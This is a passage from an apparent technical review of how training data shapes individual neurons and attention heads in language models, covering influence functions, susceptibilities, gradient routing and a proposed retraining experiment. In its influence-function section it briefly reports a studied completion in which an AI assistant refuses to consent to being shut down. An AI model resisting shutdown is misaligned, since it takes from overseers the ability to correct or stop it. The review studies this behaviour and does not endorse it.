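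The unit activated no differently on "war" than on other common words, so a search for strong activations would have missed its link to "war". The ordinary activation is not surprising, because a unit that affects whether "war" comes next has to act on the word before it.

The evidence that passages about war built this unit is thin. Predictions of "film" changed just as often after the ablation, in 57% of 74 cases, although "film" was not among the words selected for the unit from the log. The experimenters also chose their method of selecting words after several others had produced only very common or very rare words. Of the 46 units the method flagged, they could link 23 to particular words, all of them in the last layer. They counted units separately for each of the two weight matrices in an MLP layer, so some of their "neurons" are not hidden units in the usual sense.

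Keeping only the largest updates creates another bias. Other updates may have cancelled a large one, and a feature can form from many small updates in the same direction, none of which would make the list. The ablation tested what the unit does in the finished model. To test whether the passages about war caused the unit to form, the experimenters would have had to train the model again without them.

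### Storing a run or repeating it

Even for this toy model, the record took up 882 gigabytes without the embeddings. A full record needs one number per weight for every passage, so the experimenters estimated that it would take up 490 exabytes for a model with 175 billion weights trained on 700 billion tokens.

A single MLP layer needs far less storage, because each token's gradient for a read vector is just k_i x_i. For each token, we can store x_i once for the whole layer and one coefficient k_i per neuron. Irie and colleagues estimated that storing the inputs to one attention layer of GPT-3 would take 14 petabytes. Pythia 70M was trained on a similar number of tokens, about 300 billion, but its residual stream is much narrower, with 512 dimensions. Storing the inputs to one of its MLP layers at four bytes per number would take about 614 terabytes, and each neuron's coefficients would take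 another 1.2 terabytes.

Irie and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid most of this storage if the run is reproducible. The researcher trains the model once and computes x for the texts to be explained, such as a set of German sentences. During a second, identical run, the researcher calculates each training token's contribution to the response as it occurs and keeps only the totals and the largest terms. The ordinary backward pass already produces x_i, z_i and g_i, so following a few neurons adds little work beyond the second run itself.

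Studying a short interval of training takes much less computation and storage. The interval between two late Pythia checkpoints is only 0.7% of the run. For Pythia 70M, the inputs to one layer over that interval would take up 4.3 terabytes, and one neuron's coefficients about 8 gigabytes. The rerun has to start with both the weights and Adam's running averages from the first checkpoint, and rounding differences between machines can still make it differ slightly from the original run. The researcher can check for this by comparing the neuron at the end of the rerun with the same neuron in the next published checkpoint.

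## Influence functions: ranking training samples by their effect on one unit

In the three-token example, retraining without the German token lowered the neuron's response to German far more than that token's term in the sum of updates suggested. But nobody can retrain a language model once for every sample in its corpus. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result of such retraining from gradients at a single set of weights.

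### From a counterfactual to a formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N samples. Now give one sample, d, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/N) Σ_i L_i(θ) + ε L_d(θ)

The minimum moves slightly, by Δθ. At the old minimum, the gradient of the average loss was zero. At the new one, the gradient of the whole expression has to be zero. For a small shift, the gradient of the average loss changes by HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore

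HΔθ + ε∇L_d = 0, or Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L_d

Researchers usually want the effect on some measurable quantity f, such as the loss on a test sentence. The influence of d on f is the rate at which f changes as ε grows:

I_f(d) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_d

Adding a second copy of the sample corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing the sample to ε = −1/N.

Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the dot product of two gradients, which measures the immediate effect of one update. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the data. Suppose d pushes equally hard on two weights, but the average loss curves 100 times more steeply along the first. The minimum then moves 1/100 as far along the first weight as along the second, because even a small change to the first weight makes the predictions on other samples noticeably worse.

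### Making the inverse affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. The read vectors of one MLP layer in Pythia 70M contain about a million weights, so their part of the Hessian has 1.1 trillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues extended the calculation to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

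EK-FAC ignores interactions between different weight matrices. Within a matrix, each token's gradient combines two vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at the layer's output. If these vary independently, two much smaller matrices, A and S, can replace the large one. A holds the average products of pairs of input coordinates, and S holds the same averages for the output gradients. For the Pythia layer, A and S have about 4.5 million entries between them, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the large matrix. Because the two vectors are only roughly independent, EK-FAC keeps the main directions of A and S but measures how much the gradients actually vary along each pair of directions, which takes another million numbers.

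Grosse and colleagues also replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a simplified version that treats the model's outputs as if they depended linearly on the weights. Its curvature is never negative in any direction, so the researchers could ensure that the inverse exists by adding a small positive constant λ, called damping, to every curvature.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimates which training passages made a given completion more likely. In one completion, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with this completion, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-weight model, they included a science-fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Influence was spread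 over many passages. In the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of passages supplied between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the completion. The calculations covered only MLP weights, but they explained the model's outputs, not individual neurons.

### Influence on one unit

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapt the formula to a single unit of the model. They first choose a unit and a score that tracks its development, so that they know when in training it forms. They then take all derivatives, including those in the Hessian, with respect to the unit's own weights, and replace the test loss f with a probe. A probe here is a number that measures how well the unit performs its function, not a trained classifier. A positive influence means that extra weight on the sample would strengthen that function.

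The paper lists suitable choices for four kinds of unit:

| Unit | What the probe measures | Weights in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Induction head | How much the head raises the score of the token it should copy, on repeated random sequences | Query, key, value and output weights |
| Previous-token head | Attention to the preceding token, on random sequences | Query and key weights |
| MLP neuron | The neuron's activation on trigger inputs | Read and write vectors |
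| Sparse-autoencoder feature | The feature's activation, or how well it is reconstructed | Encoder and decoder vectors |

Query and key weights determine which earlier positions a head attends to, and value and output weights determine what it copies from them. Chen and colleagues treat the query and key weights as one block in the Hessian because they only work together.

Restricting the calculation to the unit's own weights takes less compute and gives a more specific result, but it leaves out indirect effects. If a sample changes a lower layer in a way that improves the unit's input, the calculation doesn't count that improvement as part of the sample's influence. Chen and colleagues accept this omission because adding up influence along every path would mix the data that built an induction head with the data that built the previous-token head it depends on.

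### The calculation for one MLP neuron

For a German detector, the trigger inputs would be German text. Let x′ be the neuron's input at a position in that text. The probe is then

f = average of φ(r·x′ + b)

For a training sample with positions t, the read vector's gradient is the sum of φ′(z_t)(w·g_t)x_t, as before. Leaving out the bias, the damping and the eigenvalue correction, and assuming that the neuron is active with slope 1 on all the trigger inputs, the influence through the read vector is

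I(d) = −(1/S) Σ_t φ′(z_t)(w·g_t) (x̄′ᵀA⁻¹x_t)

Here x̄′ is the average trigger input, and S is a single number because the neuron has one value before its activation function. The calculation is nearly the same as adding up the updates, except that x̄′ᵀA⁻¹x_t replaces the plain similarity between the two inputs.

The difference can be large. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first is 3 on all text, and the second is 1 on the 10% of text that is German and 0 on the rest. A German trigger input, (3, 1), has a plain similarity of 10 to another German input and 9 to an English one. Multiplying by A⁻¹ changes these similarities to 10 and 0. An English sample still moves the read vector, but according to the formula, the rest of the German text keeps the neuron's response to German from changing.

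The probe in the table would therefore miss much of the text that makes a neuron selective, such as the English text in the two-step example. To include it, the probe could be the average activation on German minus the average on English. In the example above, each English token would then count a ninth as much as a German token for an update of the same size, and there are nine times as many English tokens.

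A neuron's activation doesn't depend on its own write vector w, so the gradient of this probe with respect to w is zero. If the read and write vectors are separate blocks in the Hessian, a sample's effect on the write vector adds nothing to its score. Yet in the three-token example, the German token mattered mainly through the write vector.

A probe modelled on the one for induction heads would avoid this, because it would measure a(w·u_v), the amount by which the neuron directly raises the score of an expected token v. This amount depends on both vectors. A single neuron is also small enough that EK-FAC is unnecessary. In Pythia 70M, its two vectors have 1,024 weights in total, so a computer can easily invert their complete Gauss–Newton matrix, including the interactions between the reading and writing weights. Chen and colleagues report no experiment on an MLP neuron, so these points follow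 from the formula but are untested.

### Deleting and duplicating samples

For attention heads, they did test the scores, by retraining. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights from scratch, with the official settings, data order and seed, and saved many more checkpoints than the public suite has. For each model they picked the strongest induction head and a previous-token head, and scored every training sample in the window of steps in which the head formed. A sample here is a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The settings for the induction heads were:

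| Model | Steps in the window | Samples scored | Top samples duplicated | Step at which the copies went in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 900 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 (9.8%) | 800 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 (9.8%) | 700 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 (12.2%) | 600 |

The researchers deleted samples by masking the samples' gradients, which left the rest of the training order intact. They deleted the same number of samples as in the table, except in the largest model, where they deleted 80,000. The paper gives 10% as the upper limit for both interventions, though the duplicates in the largest model slightly exceeded it. In control runs, they deleted or duplicated an equal number of random samples.

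Deleting the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened both kinds of head, while deleting random ones made almost no difference. Duplicating the top-ranked samples made the heads form sooner than duplicating random ones did. These results held for all four model sizes. The researchers also ablated the 14M model's induction head at different points in each run. Ranking the runs by how much this damaged copying gave the same order as ranking them by attention score.

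Samples chosen by simpler rules had a weaker effect than the top-ranked samples. This was true of a control set that matched the top samples in repeated two- and three-token sequences, entropy and subject area, and of samples ranked only by a probe of the head's attention pattern. The second result suggests that what the head copies matters as well as where it attends.

### Delayed heads that still form

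The runs with deletions and duplications eventually reached similar head scores. The samples affected when a head formed, but the remaining text was enough to form it. The results therefore don't support Chen and colleagues' description of the deleted samples as necessary for the heads to develop.

The distribution of the scores helps explain why. It has a heavy tail, with a few samples scoring far above the rest. In the 14M model, the top 10% of positively scored samples supplied up to half of the total positive influence, so the other 90% supplied at least half.

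In another test on the 14M model, the researchers replaced the top samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with top samples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random ones. Even when they masked 95% of the samples in the window, the induction score rose noticeably. They conclude that induction heads form through steady accumulation and that high-scoring samples only make them form sooner.

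They also cite the even spread of high-scoring samples across the window, but this is weaker evidence. As written, their algorithm scores all samples with one set of weights, and similar documents appear throughout a shuffled corpus, so we would expect an even spread whether or not a sample's influence changes during training.

### What induction heads need from the data

The samples that most strengthened the 14M model's induction head were highly repetitive, and many were LaTeX or XML. One XML file listed terminal colours, each as a long encoded string almost identical to the one before. Other samples contained code, database rows, or the letters "Aczg" repeated many times.

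This makes sense, because an induction head lowers the loss only where a sequence recurs. In ordinary prose, memorised word pairs often also predict the next token, which weakens the head's training signal, as happened in Musat and colleagues' small transformers. Memorised pairs don't help predict an arbitrary encoded string, so files that repeat many such strings probably keep the signal strong.

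To test whether the structure of these samples was enough, Chen and colleagues gave the 14M model's top 2,000 samples to another language model, DeepSeek-V3. It extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate text from them. Adding the generated text during training raised the induction scores of all four models at the end of the window:

| Model | Without generated text | With generated text |
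|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the 160M model's own top samples raised its score only to 0.521. In the 14M model, generated text worked better than natural top samples with up to 50,000 samples but worse with 100,000, perhaps because the patterns became redundant.

The same samples tended to help every induction head in the model. In the 14M model, the top 100,000 samples for one head scored roughly ten times lower on most heads that don't do induction, and duplicating or deleting them changed the other induction heads too. In the 160M model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, and one stopped behaving like an induction head. The ranking therefore identifies data that favour induction, but it doesn't explain why one particular head learned induction and another didn't.

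### In-context learning

Earlier researchers had noticed that induction heads appear at about the same time as in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text in a passage to predict what comes later. Chen and colleagues measured this ability on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. A more negative difference means the model benefits more from context. When they duplicated the top samples for an induction head, both this benefit and the head's score grew. When they deleted the samples, both developed more slowly than with the original data.

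This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but the intervention wasn't limited to the head. Training on a duplicated XML file updates every weight in the model, so it could improve the use of context through other heads or MLP neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these possible confounders. To rule them out, one could duplicate the samples but prevent them from updating the induction heads.

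### Far from a minimum

The influence formula is derived at a minimum of the loss, but training is about as far from a minimum as it ever gets while a head or neuron is forming. Suppose a neuron has read strength p, write strength q and output pq, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If p and q are both 0.01, the loss curves downwards along the direction in which both grow, with a curvature of about −1. The exact formula then predicts that increasing the training example's weight in the loss by ε would shrink both p and q by 0.01ε, when it would actually make them grow faster.

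The Gauss–Newton matrix gets the direction right, but the size of the predicted change depends almost entirely on the damping. It is 50ε without damping, about 1ε with λ = 0.01, and 0.1ε with λ = 0.1. A ranking can still be correct if the error is similar for all samples, but an estimate of how much later or weaker a unit would have formed is unreliable even then.

Grosse and colleagues explain that, away from a minimum, the damped formula estimates how the current weights would change to reduce the loss on one sample while staying close to their current values and keeping predictions on the other data nearly the same. This estimate is local, so it doesn't follow the change through the rest of training. They checked their scores against this local standard rather than actual retraining, and expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits.

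*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicts that a sample's influence can peak or change sign when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. Its experiments confirm this in a small model that learns a hierarchy of features, and they find similarly sudden changes in language models for tokens such as delimiters and repeated patterns. English text could affect a German detector in this way. Early in training, firing on English might strengthen whatever the neuron first responded to, and later it would produce the errors that make the neuron selective. Influence scores from a single checkpoint would capture only one of these effects.

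Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on finished models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the method performed poorly in most tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

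The retraining results therefore support Mechanistic Data Attribution more strongly than its derivation does. The method may have worked for induction heads because repetitive text seems to favour them throughout the window, so even a local estimate finds useful samples. A unit whose training signal reverses during the window would be a harder test.

### From heads to neurons

The largest gap is that the retraining experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested only attention heads, in models of at most 160 million weights. Chen and colleagues also ranked samples for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but did not retrain those models. The top-ranked samples contained repeated phrases, tables and code.

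The evidence for sparse-autoencoder features is preliminary and qualitative. In Pythia 70M, the top samples for one feature contained LaTeX math, and those for another contained many line breaks. Such samples could rank highly because they activate the feature, which wouldn't show that they helped to create it. The features also belong to the autoencoder, which is a separate network, so even a successful retraining test would have to show that the language model changed and not just the autoencoder's fit to it.

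Two later methods attribute internal features to fine-tuning data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures each training example's influence on activation along a direction for a trait such as "evil", rather than on the test loss. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the trait weaker. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) traces a linear model of refusal, built on sparse-autoencoder features, to 200 fine-tuning examples. However, the linear model matched the language model's refusals on only 64–70% of held-out prompts. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has most of its features, so neither method explains how pre-training produced them.

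The calculation is practical for a single neuron. Scoring about a million samples for the induction head in Pythia 70M took 16.8 GPU-hours. The same 1,000-step window includes the period around step 512 when most of the model's German detectors peaked. Neuron 669 would be a natural target, but the controls would need more care than they did for induction heads. Random samples from the Pile contain little German, so outperforming them would show only that German text helps to form a German detector. High-scoring German samples would have to outperform other German samples, and researchers would also have to track the other detectors in case one took over neuron 669's role.

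## Changing the data or the gradient to test what caused a neuron

Ranking training samples by influence predicts what would happen if the training data were changed. Retraining without the samples ranked highest for induction heads delayed the heads, as predicted, but they still formed. Researchers can run sharper tests by changing how much a whole pattern counts during training, or by keeping the text the same and choosing which weights each token can update.

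### How a component responds to a shift in the data

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how one component of a trained model would respond to a small change in the training text, such as more German or more repeated phrases. They call this response a susceptibility, after the physics term for how strongly a material reacts to a magnetic field.

The method considers a whole cloud of possible weights around the trained weights w*. A setting w has a probability proportional to

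exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

Here L is the average loss, nβ determines how strongly the cloud avoids settings with a high loss, and γ keeps it close to w*. For a component such as an attention head, let φ be the rise in average loss when only that component's weights move away from w*. If a small share h of the training text shifts to a new source, the cloud changes shape, and so does the average of φ. The susceptibility is the rate of this change:

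χ = (1/nβ) d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on the new source minus the loss on the ordinary text. The covariance needs no retraining. Baker and colleagues sample the cloud by taking gradient steps with added noise, and record how φ and the loss on each token vary together.

They compare each token's value with the average for that component. A negative value means changes that damage the component usually make the token less likely, so the component helps to predict it. A positive value means the opposite.

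A model with one weight shows how a susceptibility differs from an influence function. Let δ be the weight's distance from its best value, ½kδ² the rise in average loss, and gδ + ½cδ² the change in one token's loss. The susceptibility is then proportional to k − c and doesn't depend on the slope g, whereas the influence function does. If the token's own loss is also lowest at δ = 0, then g = 0 and the token has no influence. It can still have a large negative susceptibility if its loss rises much more sharply than the average as the weight moves, making c much larger than k.

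The definition allows other choices of φ, such as a German detector's response to German minus its response to other text. In the one-weight model, if φ is proportional to δ, the susceptibility equals the damped influence formula up to a constant factor. Baker and colleagues note that influence functions are a special case of their measure.

They tested the method on a transformer with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP neurons. They computed each head's susceptibility to thousands of tokens and looked for groups of heads whose values varied together. The strongest pattern was common to all heads and mostly separated the starts of words from their endings. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the others in all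 four training seeds.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training and mapped tokens so that those with similar susceptibilities were close together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction circuit formed, tokens that complete a repeated pair moved away from the rest. The map also showed an unexpected "fin" of space characters, arranged by how many spaces came before them. The overall layout was very similar in all four seeds, although the heads responsible for each structure differed. In this model, the text and architecture seem to have more influence on which structures develop than on which head carries each one.

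### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose training data. Let dμ list the desired changes in the averages of several components, and let dh list changes in how much each kind of text counts. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

where χ is now a matrix with one row per component and one column per kind of text. The smallest change in the data that produces the desired result is

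dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse even when a matrix isn't square. If no combination of χ's columns gives the desired change, no reweighting of those texts can produce it exactly.

Under the formula, strengthening or weakening the induction circuit reduces to changing the loss weight of tokens that score strongly on the second pattern. Wang and Murfet retrained the 3-million-parameter model with four different values of this weight, using four seeds for each.

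| Weight on induction tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hardly any formation |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier and became stronger |
| 4 | Formed earlier and became stronger, often three |

The zero-weight result is stronger evidence of necessity than the earlier deletion of about a tenth of the samples from one window, because Wang and Murfet removed the signal from strong induction patterns throughout training. The model seems to need this kind of text, even if it doesn't need any particular tenth of it.

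The comparison still leaves some doubt because none of the four settings reweights an equal number of unrelated tokens. Wang and Murfet also didn't try simply choosing tokens that repeat an earlier pair, so the experiment doesn't show that susceptibilities work better than that rule. The zero-weight models also responded somewhat differently to word parts, numbers and opening brackets. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model.

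Their second experiment tested whether data can determine which algorithm a whole model learns. Small transformers had to recognise correctly nested strings of up to 40 brackets. Every incorrect string in the training set had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify all the training strings correctly by either checking the nesting or just counting. Test strings such as "))((" distinguish the two algorithms, because their counts match but their nesting is wrong.

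According to the theory behind patterning, when two solutions have equal loss, training favours the one whose weights have more slack, meaning they can vary further without raising the loss. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would reduce one solution's slack more than the other's. They found two kinds. The first are correct strings followed by two extra closing brackets. The second are strings whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two, and in which closing brackets mostly outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. They added many examples of each kind to a separate copy of the training set and trained 100 models on each.

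| Training set | Mean accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With extra "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

All 100 models in the second row learned to count. The new data changed which algorithm the models learned, even though every added string has the same label under both rules.

Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but only the first happened for the predicted reason. The "almost equal" strings should have reduced the slack of the counting solution, but they increased the slack of both solutions, and of the nesting solution more. Wang and Murfet suspect that their changes were too large for a formula meant for small ones. Because an intervention can have the expected outcome even when the explanation is wrong, researchers need to measure the proposed cause too.

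### Choosing which neurons learn

Changing the data affects every weight that learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the data unchanged and restrict which parts of the network each token can update. For an activation a and a mask m, the training program replaces a with

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where "stop" is a stop-gradient. The prediction doesn't change, but m scales the gradient passing through the activation, and m = 0 blocks it completely.

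Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights on educational web text. Wherever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradient at every coordinate of the residual stream except the first, in layers 6 to 18. After training, the unembedding rows most closely aligned with that coordinate belonged to "California" and its variants, followed by " Oregon", " Colorado" and " Texas", even though the researchers had not blocked gradients for the other states. Adding a single number to the coordinate during generation made the model write about California.

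This spread to related, unrouted tokens is an example of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that once the chosen units represent a feature, those units also improve predictions on unlabelled text, which leaves less error to train the same feature elsewhere.

This effect can be strong. In the earlier example, two neurons shared one error, and the weaker one ended with 20% of the contribution. If only the weaker neuron is allowed to learn from labelled examples, while both neurons still contribute to every prediction, plain gradient descent raises its share to 36% when a tenth of the examples are labelled and 96% when half are.

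Cloud and colleagues tested partial labelling on children's stories, using a model with 28 million weights. They directed selected tokens from stories about forests or trees to extra MLP neurons, then deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, the deletion raised the loss on forest stories more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also worsened predictions on other stories. A comparison model used separate MLP modules for forest stories and all other text, with only one active at a time. Deleting its forest module didn't raise the loss on forest stories unless every such story had a label. This fits the absorption account, because the forest module took no part in predicting unlabelled stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them.

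A neuron can learn other things besides the feature routed to it. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to the first 80 MLP neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons had also learned much else. The larger effect on biology that the researchers wanted appeared only after they briefly retrained the model on web text and then on two biology samples, which left increases of 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text.

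### Spanish on 64 neurons

The closest experiment to the German neuron is in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they set aside 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish could update only these units inside the layers. For a labelled portion of the English text, they set the Spanish units to zero so that the model would learn to work without them. All other text trained the model normally.

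In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After training, the researchers set the Spanish units to zero. The model then predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The proportion was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

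Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients in a finished model with all masks switched off. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the Spanish units than in the rest of the model, and English text produced smaller ones. This difference could maintain the separation once it existed. However, the units outside the Spanish group received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is surprising given the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients also matters.

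Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add a small MLP module for each labelled subject and switch it on for text about that subject. In a model trained on children's stories, they removed the module for stories about deadlines. The model's loss on those stories then matched that of an ordinary model 61% of the way through training, compared with 65% for a model that had never seen the labelled deadline stories. The module held most of what was specific to the topic, even though 30% of the labelled batches also updated the shared weights. In models of up to 5 billion weights, removing the module still worked about as well as leaving out the data.

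### What routing leaves open about ordinary training

These experiments show that controlling where the gradient goes can be enough to determine where a feature forms. The neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training, so any suitable group could have received the Spanish text. But the Spanish experiment also switched those neurons off on some English text, so controlling the gradient wasn't the only thing keeping them selective.

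Routing replaces the usual competition between neurons with a rule, so it can't show why neuron 669 became a German detector in Pythia 70M. It also can't show whether a small early advantage would have been enough, because the masks apply throughout training.

Neurons can separate into groups even without masks. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports almost completely separate groups of neurons for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code in ordinary language models, but no such groups for school subjects. It attributes the difference to tokens, because Chinese and English text mostly use different ones, while biology and physics questions share most of their English vocabulary. This could explain why language detectors form so readily, but it doesn't predict which neuron will become one.

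A test of how a neuron formed must also start before the neuron forms. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied gradient masking to a model that already had the knowledge it was meant to isolate. After the part designated to hold that knowledge was deleted, the rest of the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge. Masking had controlled where new learning went without moving what the model already knew.

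### A proposed test of the German neuron

The following procedure is a proposal for tracing how neuron 669 formed, and its costs are estimates.

**Define the measure.** Use held-out text in German, English, Dutch and several other languages. Let d be the average input to the neuron's layer on German text minus the average on the other languages, and let r be the neuron's read vector. Its selectivity is

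S = r·d

The bias cancels out. Researchers should also measure how much the loss on German text rises when they ablate the neuron. If the neuron responds to Dutch as strongly as to German, it isn't a German detector, and the study should use a broader target.

To find when the neuron formed, one can rerun the first 1,000 steps from the original starting weights and save a checkpoint every ten steps. This takes 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7% of a full run. Comparing the rerun with the public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 shows whether it has reproduced the neuron. If S rises mainly after step 1,000, the search has to cover later steps, but it can stop at step 3,000 because the neuron could already detect German well by then.

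**Log the updates.** The change in selectivity at each step splits exactly into two parts:

ΔS = Δr·d_new + r_old·Δd

The first part of the rise in S comes from changes to the neuron's own read vector, and the second from changes in the embeddings and lower layers. If the second part accounts for most of the rise, the neuron's own updates weren't the main cause, and researchers need to trace the weights below it. Measuring d at each step on 20,000 tokens of test text adds about 1% to the number of tokens processed. The log also has to include weight decay and Adam's running averages, and its entries must add up to the actual change in r.

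**The gradient can be split** by language and by whether the error came from the next token or a later one. A second backward pass that blocks gradients from later positions isolates the next-token part. If the neuron formed because it helped predict common German words, next-token errors on German text should have turned its write vector towards those words. If errors on later tokens mainly caused that turn, this explanation is wrong. If the updates from English text lowered S overall, English corrections did not make the neuron selective, unlike in the two-step example.

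Ranking the documents starts with counting the German samples, which would number about 10,000 if they make up 1% of the window's 1,024,000. The next step is to score each sample by its effect on S and on how much the neuron raises common German words. This should take about 17 GPU-hours, as it did for the induction head in the same model. The scoring should then be repeated at several checkpoints, because if the rankings disagree, no single list of responsible documents fits the whole window.

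### Retraining and controls

The ranking is useful only if it predicts what happens in new runs. Those runs should remove samples by masking their gradients, as Chen and colleagues did. After step 1,000, training should continue normally until step 3,000 to give a delayed neuron time to form.

| Intervention in the first 1,000 steps | Control | Result that would refute the account |
|---|---|---|
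| Remove the 2,500 top-ranked German samples | Remove 2,500 matched, lower-ranked German samples | Selectivity falls equally in both, so the ranking only identifies German text |
| Remove all German samples | Remove as many samples in other languages | The neuron forms on schedule without German text |
| Block German updates to this neuron only | Block other updates to it, equal in number and total size | It still becomes a German detector, so it didn't need its own German updates |
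| Block all other updates to this neuron | Ordinary training | It becomes just as selective, so it didn't need corrections from other languages |

The last two interventions apply gradient routing to a single neuron. The rest of the model still learns from all the text, which separates the effect of German text on this neuron from its effect on the rest of the model.

Matched German samples should have similar lengths, positions in training and frequencies of common German words. Matching by topic alone isn't enough. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes models trained on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, where almost no knowledge passed from one copy to the other, even in a model with 7 billion weights. A control on the same topic but with different tokens could therefore train quite different parts of the network.

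Five seeds would be a reasonable minimum. If an intervention has no effect, all five comparisons would point in the predicted direction only once in 32 times. The number 669 wouldn't identify the same detector in a run with different starting weights, so researchers would have to choose the most selective lasting detector in each unchanged run and make a new ranking for it. Training eight versions of the run, including the ordinary one, with five seeds each would take 40 runs of 6.3 billion tokens. That is about 250 billion tokens in total, less than one full training run of Pythia 70M.

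Each run also needs a search of all the MLP neurons for new German detectors, since the original run had many short-lived ones. Turnover in the control runs shows how much change to expect by chance. If another neuron detects German instead and the loss on German text stays the same, the removed documents influenced where the feature formed, but it could form without them. If no replacement appears, a probe on the whole layer can test whether the feature has spread over many neurons. There is good evidence that the documents were needed for the feature itself only if German becomes harder to detect from the whole layer and predictions on German text get worse.

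The neuron's later role in completing German phrases needs a separate experiment, because that role began to develop only around step 20,000. Following it for another 10,000 steps would take 21 billion tokens per run. With the same 40 runs, the total would be about 840 billion tokens, nearly as many as in three full training runs.
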